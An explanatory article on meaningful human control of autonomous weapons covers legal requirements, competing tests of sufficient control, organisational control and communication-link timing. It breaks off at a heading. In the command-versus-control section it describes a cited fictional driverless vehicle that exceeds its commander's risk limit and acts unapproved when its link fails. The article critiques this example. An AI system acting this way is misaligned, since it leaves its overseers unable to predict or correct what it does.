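# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons: what makes it sufficient, and how it is measured and designed for

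## What meaningful human control means

Human control over an attack is meaningful when it is substantial enough to meet legal and moral demands, rather than merely formal. The phrase "meaningful human control" is used in the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human action. According to *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), a Human Rights Watch report that argues for a treaty, almost every government that had spoken on the subject by 2020 thought people must keep some role in the use of force. Governments still disagree about how large that role must be.

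### How an autonomous weapon attacks

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons attack. The sequence is the same for crude and sophisticated weapons. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, the sensor pattern that triggers an attack, such as the infrared signature of a type of tank. If the readings match, the weapon strikes without anyone approving that particular strike.

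None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine works this way, triggered by a footstep or a passing vehicle, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also counts some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target, and ships' anti-missile guns when they run in automatic mode. The definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or that home in on a target a person has already picked, and software that recommends targets to a human.

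Suppose a commander, the person who orders an attack and answers for its legality, sends a loitering munition to search 100 square kilometres for two hours, with an air-defence radar as its target profile. The commander knows what kind of object should trigger the weapon, but not which radar it will hit, exactly when and where it will strike, or who will be nearby. This uncertainty exists even when everything works as designed, so it is separate from the risk that any weapon can miss or malfunction.

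The profile may also match the wrong object. A merchant ship is unlikely to match a military submarine's signature, as the ICRC points out, but a profile for utility trucks taken over by soldiers may equally match trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator (the person who activates, supervises or can stop the weapon) watching in real time. But in August 2026 Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters that armies now use them in broader environments (Al-Monitor, 2026). Experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon aimed directly at people, but attacks on objects can also kill people. According to a New York Times report relayed by Asia Times, a Russian drone that used AI to decide where and when to strike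 hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, sorts weapons this way. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) noted in 2013 that the Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" is an on-the-loop weapon.

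The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in a process, which is not enough to tell whether the person controls anything. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) argued that the Pentagon should stop using them. One problem is that the label depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead.

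The labels also don't specify how well the operator must exercise control. An operator counts as being in the loop even when not paying attention. DiNapoli gives the example of C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but a former operator described the job as pressing a button, with little more time than a person needs to react.

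The labels also draw attention to the person at the console and away from the people who designed it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

Human Rights Watch had conceded part of this from the start, since it treated on-the-loop weapons with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop. In a working paper for governments, the ICRC (2019) called supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off absolute minimum requirements, but added that even well-designed intervention was "no panacea".

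The labels can mislead in the other direction too. If a ship's gun is set to fire automatically for a few minutes over empty sea at anything approaching at missile speed, its crew has a good idea of what it will hit. An operator who approves targets one by one from a list she cannot check may have a much poorer idea. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reported in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that some people hold a version of this view. They think a reliable, predictable design can provide enough control without a human decision on each target.

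### What the control is for

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, anyone who plans or carries out an attack must meet three requirements. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out.

Distinction means telling civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A requisitioned civilian vehicle that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective during the trip but not afterwards, even though the shape that a sensor picks up stays the same.

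Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the strike lands, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. An operator who cannot see what is happening, or cannot stop the weapon, cannot carry out that last duty.

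The ICRC concludes that users must judge all of this when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might make across the whole area and period of its operation. It thinks they can do this only with strict limits on where, when and against what the weapon may operate.

Two further reasons for control do not depend on these rules. The first is responsibility. Courts hold commanders liable for the crimes of subordinates over whom they had effective control, and punishing someone for what a weapon did beyond their control would be legally difficult and arguably unjust. The second is human dignity. On this view, a machine should not decide who dies, because it reduces people to data points and cannot grasp the value of a life. Better sensors might address some of the legal concerns but not this objection, and it is unclear whether human control fully addresses it either. The coalition campaigning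 against these weapons would ban any system that selects people as targets, even one under meaningful human control.

### From a British policy paper to a working list

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Under the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine, however, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, provided that its controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the small British organisation Article 36, examined this mismatch and called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control", though others had already spoken of "human control".

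Article 36 named three requirements. Planners and operators need information about the target area, the reason each target was suggested, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 argued that setting a mission's parameters alone is not enough, since someone does that even for a fully autonomous weapon.

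Much of the argument depends on the words "individual attacks". If a commander could treat a month of strikes across a province as one attack, a single legal judgement would cover many events that nobody had considered. Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, used this point to answer the British doctrine. He argued that the law is addressed to people. In his view, a machine programmed to strike the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process, however good it becomes, and does not apply a rule, so a person must make a fresh legal judgement for each attack.

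The Protocol supports Moyes's argument by placing the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But it does not limit how long an attack may last or how much ground it may cover, and Moyes accepted that one attack can include several targets. The argument therefore establishes that a person must judge, but not how far in advance or for how many strikes at once.

Critics complained that "meaningful" is vague. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone defined the elements of control, and UNIDIR observed that international humanitarian law already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Paul Scharre, an analyst cited by UNIDIR, raised a more awkward objection, which was that many uncontroversial weapons already in service would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014. Either those standards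 were too strict, or armed forces have long operated without meaningful control and few people objected.

Spelling out the elements was the aim of Heather Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that she and Moyes wrote for a UN meeting in Geneva in April 2016. They started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a human who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From there they derived four elements:

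- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and that fails without catastrophe when it does fail;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, while the information behind it is still relevant, and the possibility of timely intervention afterwards;
- accountability to a certain standard, for the commander and for the organisations that produce the system.

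Roff and Moyes spread these over three periods: design and training before a conflict, the attacks themselves, and accountability afterwards. They also insisted on control at the tactical level, so that a general's broad order cannot replace judgement about a particular attack. Under their third element, they allowed the timely intervention to come from another machine when a system is faster than any human, but it is hard to see how that alone could count as human control.

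### The Campaign's three groups of components

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, turned this thinking into a scheme for a treaty. Its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) lists ten items, if predictability and reliability count as one, in three groups that correspond closely to three families of factors. Technological factors are properties of the equipment that make control possible. Conditional factors are limits on use, and match what the Campaign calls operational components. Decision-making factors are what the people in control know, how well they judge, and how much time and authority they have.

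| Item in the Campaign's scheme | What it means in practice | Family of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the operational environment | The operator knows who and what is in the area | Decision-making |
| Understanding of how the system functions | The operator knows what it might identify as a target, including by mistake | Decision-making |
| Sufficient time for deliberation | The operator can weigh the case before the strike | Decision-making |
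| Predictability and reliability | The weapon behaves as people expect, and does so consistently | Technological |
| Relaying relevant information | The weapon shows the operator what it has detected | Technological |
| Ability to intervene after activation | A person can still stop the attack | Technological |
| Time between legal assessment and force | The facts behind the judgement have had little time to change | Conditional |
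| Duration of operation | The weapon stops searching after a set period | Conditional |
| Nature and size of the area | The weapon stays where people know the surroundings | Conditional |
| Permissible types of targets | The weapon may attack, say, materiel but not people | Conditional |

The Campaign does not list a communication link, the two-way data connection that a distant operator needs to receive information and intervene. It also leaves out the limit on the number of attacks that the ICRC recommends. Under decision-making, it covers knowledge and time but not the quality of judgement, so a well-informed operator who habitually defers to the machine would still meet its requirements. It treats accountability only as a reason for wanting control, whereas Roff and Moyes make it a separate element.

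Some governments prefer "judgment" or "intervention" to "control", but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) rejected both terms because they imply a weaker human role. A person can judge correctly but have no means of acting on that judgment.

The Campaign considers no single item sufficient and expects the items to work together, but it gives no rule for deciding when a combination is enough. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed tests for this, and governments have negotiated their own wording.

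Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave the simplest case of failure, a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Suppose instead that an operator sits in a control room far from the front, and a red box appears around a vehicle on her screen with the word "hostile" and a ten-second countdown. The weapon will fire only if she presses a button, so she is in the loop, and by the strict definition the weapon is not autonomous. She presses the button, but the screen does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. She also does not know which features of the vehicle produced the label, and ten seconds is too short to ask anyone.

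Giving the operator two minutes would change little if the screen showed nothing more. Live video would help if it arrived in time and she had the authority to refuse. Her commander could also have limited the weapon to attacking tanks, in an area civilians had left, for the next twenty minutes, which would leave her far less to guess when she pressed the button.

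## Tests of when human control is sufficient

Philosophers, lawyers and defence analysts have proposed several tests of when human control over an attack is sufficient. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on fails all of them, but the tests give different results for weapons that armed forces might want to use.

A hypothetical mission shows how the tests differ. A commander launches a munition to search 40 square kilometres of farmland for one hour and strike the first armoured vehicle it finds. Scouts saw enemy tanks there in the morning. Nobody can contact the munition after launch. In trials, it reliably recognised armoured hulls, but some ambulances also have armoured hulls, and its radar cannot detect the red cross that marks them. Farmers still use the roads, but the commander does not know when.

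### An informed decision and a tested weapon

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worked backwards from weapons already in use. They looked at soldiers entering a building, at pilots and ships' crews firing at targets beyond sight, and at the automatic defences that at least 30 countries use against incoming missiles, rockets and planes. They judged that people controlled the weapon in all these cases, although a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide and may know the target only through sensors and computers. From these cases they drew three essential components:

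- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they are doing is lawful;
- developers have designed and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its operators, so that people control its use effectively.

A weapon that nobody can recall after launch may still be under sufficient human control. Horowitz and Scharre accept "fire and forget" missiles because trained users understand their limitations and how they behave in particular surroundings. One person does not have to know everything, so a pilot may rely on colleagues who chose the target, and each of them is accountable for their own part.

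The search munition could therefore pass without a communication link if the commander knew enough about the farmland. In this case she cannot judge whether a strike would be lawful, because ambulances or farmers may be on the roads. It would pass if the farmers had left and scouts had accounted for every medical vehicle.

The test depends mostly on what counts as "enough" information. Horowitz and Scharre define this as whatever a person needs to make an informed decision about lawfulness. The answer therefore depends on the law of armed conflict, which does not specify how old a scout's report may be.

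### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started from moral responsibility. They adapted "guidance control", a concept from the debate about free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed it, held that people control what they do when their actions come from their own capacity to recognise reasons and respond to them, even if those actions also have causes outside the person. Applied to actions that people carry out through machines, the idea yields two conditions:

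- Tracking: the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts around it, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the result.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

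Suppose the munition finds a tank whose crew have climbed out and raised their hands. Their surrender is a reason not to attack, but a munition that senses only the hull cannot respond to it. It therefore fails the tracking condition, as it would with an ambulance.

Giving an operator a stop button would not necessarily fix this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally. Tracking also does not require a human at the trigger. If commanders confine the munition to places without civilians, and engineers build it to abort its attack when it detects a medical marking, the people and the weapon together respond to more of the relevant reasons. A more autonomous weapon could then be under better control than a cruder one with a stop button.

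The tracing condition is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. An engineer who knows that the munition confuses ambulances with troop carriers, and who accepts blame for it, could meet the condition even if the commander, who has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, knows nothing of the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary, which leaves open whether together they are sufficient.

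### Three human roles and five levels of control

In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) derived their test from three familiar objections to autonomous weapons, each of which gives the human a role. The objections are that these weapons would break the law of armed conflict, leave nobody accountable and offend human dignity.

- Fail-safe: a person must be able to keep a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or into excessive harm to them.
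- Accountability: someone's part in the attack must be such that a court could hold them responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- Moral agency: a person, and not a machine, must take the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

To say how much control these roles require, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It runs from most human control to least:

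- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
- L5: a program selects and attacks targets on the basis of the mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

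By default, every weapon must operate at L1 or L2 unless states have agreed on an exception, which they would write as an "if-then" rule about what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. L3 may be enough when people have already chosen the target during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. L3 is also the minimum for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, so that someone can check whether the enemy has stopped fighting. L4 may be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so weapons with these features need control closer to L1 or L2.

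The search munition operates at L5 and fails. If the army added a video feed and a veto, it would move to L4 and still fail, because its purpose is offensive. Over farmland with civilians, it would have to report possible targets and wait for a person to choose.

Like the "in the loop" labels, the levels describe who does what, but not how well they do it. An operator at L2 who always clicks the top suggestion has less control than a careful operator at L3. Amoroso and Tamburrini address this problem separately, by requiring that operators be trained not to trust the weapon blindly and that weapons be able to explain, in terms people understand, why they propose a target. They concede that the more advanced AI-based weapons cannot yet provide such explanations well.

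It can also be hard to decide which level a mission belongs to. For example, a commander might identify a line of tanks and then fire a salvo of missiles that allocate the tanks among themselves. This could be classed as L5, because each missile formally selects its own target, or as L1, because in substance the commander chose the tanks.

### Five linked elements

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, thought the rival lists looked contradictory mainly because their authors had left out how the items depend on one another. He collected statements by governments, campaigners and scholars from 2013 to 2021 and reduced them to five elements, which he arranged in the order in which they matter when an armed force plans an attack:

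- awareness of the weapon and of the surroundings in which it will operate;
- weaponeering, the military term for choosing the type and quantity of weapons that suit a target;
- context control, meaning limits on the circumstances in which the weapon operates;
- prediction of what the weapon will do there;
- accountability for the result.

Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and limits make prediction possible, and accountability depends on these earlier elements. Kwik lists three ways awareness fails: people know too little about the system, trust it too much, or lack information about the surroundings.

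In the farmland case, one gap in the commander's knowledge can damage every later step. Suppose she has never heard that the munition mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. She then has no reason to pick a different weapon or to keep this one away from the road to the field hospital. She predicts that it will hit a tank. Afterwards she can honestly say that she did not know, which makes it harder to hold her responsible.

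This makes Kwik's scheme good for locating what went wrong. It is less helpful for deciding whether control was sufficient, because the order of the elements does not determine how accurate a prediction must be. A peer reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also described two of the elements, predictability and accountability, as goals of control rather than parts of it. That seems right at least for accountability, since a court can punish a commander for an attack she never controlled.

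### Where the verdicts part

Two variations on the mission show further differences between the tests. In the first, the munition spends 20 minutes searching ten square kilometres of desert where scouts have just seen tanks and nobody else. In the second, it searches the farmland as before, but sends live video to the operator, who can veto the strike. The papers proposing the tests do not assess these missions, so the verdicts below are inferences from the tests' conditions.

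| Test | Desert, 20 minutes, no link | Farmland, one hour, no link | Farmland, one hour, with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Fails: the commander knows too little | Could pass, if the operator can recognise an ambulance in time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Doubtful: the munition cannot respond to a surrender | Fails on tracking | Could pass, if the operator sees the reasons that matter and can act on them |
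| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails: crewed targets need approval (L3) | Fails | Fails: a veto (L4) is enough only for defence |
| Kwik | Probably passes: the commander can predict what it will hit | Fails on prediction | Could pass, if the video gives the operator real awareness |

The desert mission is the most revealing case because no civilians are at risk. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions are met even though the munition picks which tank to destroy. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person to look at the tank first, since it has a crew. The disagreement is about whether enemy soldiers, too, are owed a human decision before a weapon kills them, and a more accurate munition would not settle it. A supporter of Horowitz and Scharre's looser view could add that an artillery shell gives a tank crew no chance to surrender either.

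Armed forces have sometimes chosen stricter human control themselves. Britain's Brimstone missile could search a defined area for armoured vehicles on its own. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

### Trading one factor against another

If every factor is necessary, a weapon that nobody can recall is not under sufficient human control, however well its user understands it. Good understanding might make up for the inability to recall the weapon if factors can offset one another.

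*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) goes furthest in letting strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. It scores a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state using it understands it, can predict it, can override it and can audit its decisions, and on how much time the state has to intervene. It then takes a weighted average of the five scores. If the weights were equal, a state that did not understand its weapon at all could still reach 0.8 by scoring 1 on the other four criteria. The result depends heavily on the weights, and the paper's literature search found no published study that sets them.

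The four older tests are stricter about trade-offs, but they all allow some. Horowitz and Scharre accept understanding before launch as a substitute for the ability to recall the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow careful design and planning to replace a person at the trigger. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a weaker role for the operator in safer surroundings, but only where states have agreed to it. Kwik accepts a less predictable weapon under tighter limits.

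Trading one factor for another makes sense when both prevent the same mistake. The army could protect the ambulance by keeping the munition away from the hospital road, or by giving an operator video and a veto, and either might be enough. Knowledge is harder to trade away because the other safeguards depend on it. Planners cannot keep the munition off a road they don't know about, and a veto is useless to an operator who cannot tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. The power to act on that knowledge is equally hard to replace. If the mission's limits don't protect the ambulance, an operator who spots it but cannot stop the strike has no control over what happens.

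This suggests a minimum that is required however strong the other controls are. Someone must know what could trigger the weapon and what else is in the area, and must be able to decide on the attack on that basis. Above this minimum, limits and later intervention can partly replace each other. If a shell lands in 30 seconds, there is little time for the facts to change, so being unable to recall it matters little. During an hour's search, a convoy could arrive and make the attack unlawful, and the user would then have a duty to cancel it. The case for a working means of stopping the weapon therefore gets stronger as the search gets longer and covers a wider area.

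Similarly, the ingredients of control come in degrees. For example, a ten-minute search is easier to foresee than an hour-long one. But a commander needs a threshold to decide whether to launch, and so does a court that may later have to decide whether she was entitled to. It seems reasonable for the threshold to rise with the danger, so that an attack near a hospital requires more control than one at sea.

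In practice, users can stretch a sliding threshold one kilometre or five minutes at a time. Amoroso and Tamburrini's fixed levels are harder to stretch, and their default requires whoever wants less control to justify it. But with fixed levels, some missions fail the test even though the people running them know very well what the weapon will hit.

### Control spread over an organisation

All these tests can be applied too narrowly, to one operator and one weapon. Ekelhof (2018), in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, described a routine mission to show how little of human control this narrow focus captures. The post draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners and gives the author's views, not the ICRC's.

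An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim point and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target, and a computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the switch and probably never sees the compound. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis during the flight.

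It is debatable whether the pilot alone has the "cognitive clarity" that Roff and Moyes require. Ekelhof argues that one should instead ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, because control is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had partly allowed for this by letting operators rely on colleagues, provided that the trust was not blind. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a similar point about teams of people and machines, in which several people may exercise control at different moments. It adds that people must make all the moral decisions.

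Ekelhof's account works well for the compound, because several people had examined that target. In the farmland, planners can approve a category of vehicle and an area, but nobody has examined the vehicle that the munition will strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to a Dutch proposal that locates control in the planning stage. They think the proposal may work for known, mapped targets but fails for targets that turn up during the mission. Spreading control over more people does not solve this problem if none of them judges the specific target.

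Another option is to require human control in both planning and design. Planners would set the targets, the area and the acceptable harm, and engineers would build the weapon to respond to the planners' reasons, as the tracking condition requires. On this view, even "full" autonomy is unproblematic, because the plan constrains a weapon just as it constrains a pilot, and a well-designed weapon might follow the plan more closely than a pilot would.

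The combination closes one gap, since engineers who know about the ambulance problem would have to tell the planners. But it works best when the situation on the ground resembles the plan. Weapons often meet situations that no plan covered, where the account must rely on design alone. An engineer can build in a response to foreseeable events, but cannot weigh the military value of a particular tank at a particular moment against the harm to a family on the road beside it.

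### Whether anyone can still exercise control

Schwarz (2018), in the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, raised the more basic doubt that the technology may wear away the human abilities that control requires. People working with computers tend to reason quickly and automatically, suppressing doubt and ignoring missing evidence. An AI system handles only what someone has turned into data, and a chair or a cat is easier to label than friendship or enmity. The speed of these systems then leaves people little time to question the result; some ship defences, for example, detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds.

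Schwarz compares this with the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms took 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. Investigators needed years to work out the cause. If nobody can follow a system's reasoning during or after the event, the person formally in charge may have no real basis for challenging it.

The argument is strongest against a last-moment veto. It is weaker against the desert mission, where the munition is simple and the commander can think before launching it. But moving the decision earlier would not help if the commander's picture of the desert came from an AI system that she could not question either. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might overcome some of the mental limits, and that meaningful human control can be useful in legislation. But she questions whether anyone would truly have made a moral decision, even if a legal standard were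 met. Of the four tests, only Amoroso and Tamburrini's makes such a decision a separate requirement.

### Strict standards as a ban under another name

Critics of strict tests suspect that they are designed so that autonomous weapons will fail them. Horowitz and Scharre noted that many proponents of meaningful human control also want a ban, and believe that autonomous weapons are unlikely to meet the standard. Their main example was a set of minimum standards published in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars. A commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to notice changes there. The commander must also be actively and mentally engaged in the attack, with time to deliberate about the target and the likely effects, and there must be a means of stopping the attack quickly.

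Horowitz and Scharre extended Scharre's objection about weapons already in service to much older weapons. Armies have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can recall a rock once it is thrown. A standard that also rules out catapults and slings does little to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

The point about full awareness is hard to answer, but the point about recall is weaker. A rock flies for a few seconds towards the place where someone threw it, while a munition that searches for an hour may strike something its user has never seen. One can therefore consistently demand a means of recall for the munition and not for the rock. Exceptions such as Amoroso and Tamburrini's also cover the missile defences that critics most want to protect.

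Their default would still rule out most offensive weapons that search for targets unaided, so the charge is a fair prediction of its effect. But to show that the default is wrong, a critic would also have to argue that such weapons should be allowed, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "control" with "command". They argue that "control" implies constant supervision, which wastes the speed of autonomous machines and depends on communication links that an enemy can disrupt. Their model is mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates, who would include the machine, decide how to carry out the task.

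The term comes from Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, who meant something more restrictive by it. Devitt was concerned with systems that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or in numbers too large to watch. The proposed remedy is an "advance control directive", written before the mission after long practice in simulations that run at a speed people can follow. It would describe:

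- the system and its vulnerabilities;
- the conditions in which it may operate;
- the missions it may carry out;
- the legal and other rules that apply;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for what;
- safety procedures;
- what happens to damaged equipment;
- the records that the system must keep.

Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives stating the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt admits that the precedent is discouraging. Much evidence indicates that such directives are not linked to the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change in ways that few patients and doctors foresee. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few well-understood functions and cannot change its mind about the agreement.

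Hepworth and colleagues give the machine more freedom. In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards, although the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the disciplined initiative expected of a good soldier.

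It may well be the right decision for an ambulance. But an armed vehicle that followed the same principle might pursue a tank out of its permitted area when the link failed, and the commander could approve the strike only after it had happened. If a machine may relax its limits, the commander can no longer use them to predict where it will attack, as Kwik's scheme requires. The comparison with a soldier is also incomplete, because a soldier who exceeds an order can be put on trial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. Devitt's directive would have allowed the vehicle to take the detour only if someone had authorised it in advance. That is the safer rule for weapons, because nobody can correct the machine's interpretation of its orders once the link has failed.

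## Communication links between the operator and the weapon

A distant operator can watch a weapon, veto its attacks or recall it only while the communication link between them works. Links often fail in battle, and control depends on what the designers set the weapon to do when the link is lost.

### What the link has to carry

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions from detecting a target to attacking it. The US military first automated single actions in this sequence, such as tracking, ranking or homing in on targets, and later built weapons that perform the whole sequence. Supervising such a weapon adds four steps: the weapon sends sensor data to the operator, she assesses the data, she sends a command back, and the weapon responds.

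The sensor data should show what the weapon has detected, what it has selected to attack and what else is nearby. Video needs the most bandwidth, which is the amount of data a link can carry each second. When bandwidth runs short, software lowers the resolution or sends fewer frames, and a red cross on a roof may turn into a few pale dots. Radio signals that carry video also travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and buildings block them. A munition diving at its target can drop behind a row of houses and lose its link just when the operator most needs to see. Relaying the signal by satellite avoids these obstacles but adds delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth, and back down.

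A poor link also makes the operator's assessment less reliable. With a delay of several seconds, she judges a scene that has already changed. A frozen picture can be worse than a blank screen, because she may mistake it for live video of a quiet street unless the display shows how old the picture is. After each interruption, she must work out again where the munition's camera is pointing.

A command to abort contains very little data, so it can get through a link too weak for video. But it is more vulnerable to jamming than the video is. A jammer drowns out a signal with noise at the receiver, and the receiver for the abort command is on the weapon, often close to the enemy's jammers. The operator may therefore still be watching the video after she has lost the ability to stop the attack. The weapon must also check that the command is genuine, since an enemy who could imitate it could call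 off attacks.

After receiving an abort command, the weapon has to turn away or disarm itself. A diving munition needs time and height to pull up, however good the link is. The weapon should also confirm that it has aborted. Without this confirmation, the operator doesn't know whether to repeat the command or warn people near the target.

A force sometimes cuts its own link to a weapon by keeping radio silence, because an enemy can locate a transmitter from its signals. A munition that receives signals without transmitting is a partial solution. The operator can still recall it if scouts report a convoy of refugees, but she cannot see what it is aiming at.

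### The timing condition

The abort window is the time between the operator's first notice of an intended attack and the last moment it can be stopped. If the clock starts when the weapon sends the notice, and stops at the last moment when an abort can still take effect, supervision is possible only if

abort window ≥ downlink delay + human assessment + uplink delay + weapon response.

Suppose the window is 30 seconds. The notice takes 1 second to reach the operator, she needs 20 seconds to assess the target, her command takes 1 second to reach the weapon, and the weapon needs 2 seconds to turn away. The total is 24 seconds, which leaves 6 to spare.

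Sending a detailed image can easily use up those 6 seconds. Suppose the operator needs a sharp still image of 2 megabytes, and the link carries 2 megabits per second. A megabyte is 8 megabits, so the image takes 8 seconds to send. Adding the original 1-second delay brings the downlink to 9 seconds and the total to 32, so the abort comes 2 seconds too late. An image a quarter of the size would bring the total down to 26 seconds, but she might need longer to interpret it or might miss the ambulance marking. Designers therefore have to set bandwidth and assessment time together.

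Average delays are a poor guide here. If the link usually takes 1 second in each direction but sometimes takes 5, the total with the longer delay is again 32 seconds. An armed force that wants to rely on a veto should check that the condition holds when delays are near the worst it expects and the operator has other alerts on her screen.

Even when the condition holds, the operator's information may be out of date. In the original example, the abort takes effect 24 seconds after the weapon sent its notice. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in that time. An operator who saw only the first image could approve a strike on an empty road without knowing that a car was about to reach it. She needs a continuing feed and the ability to change her decision, though a change in the last few seconds will still come too late.

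Designers can give the operator more time to respond by making the weapon give notice earlier. Unlike a missile, a munition that can circle can also wait for an answer before it dives. Designers separately choose what the weapon does if the answer is late or never comes. A weapon that needs approval won't attack, but one that the operator can only veto will.

### How many mistakes a veto can stop

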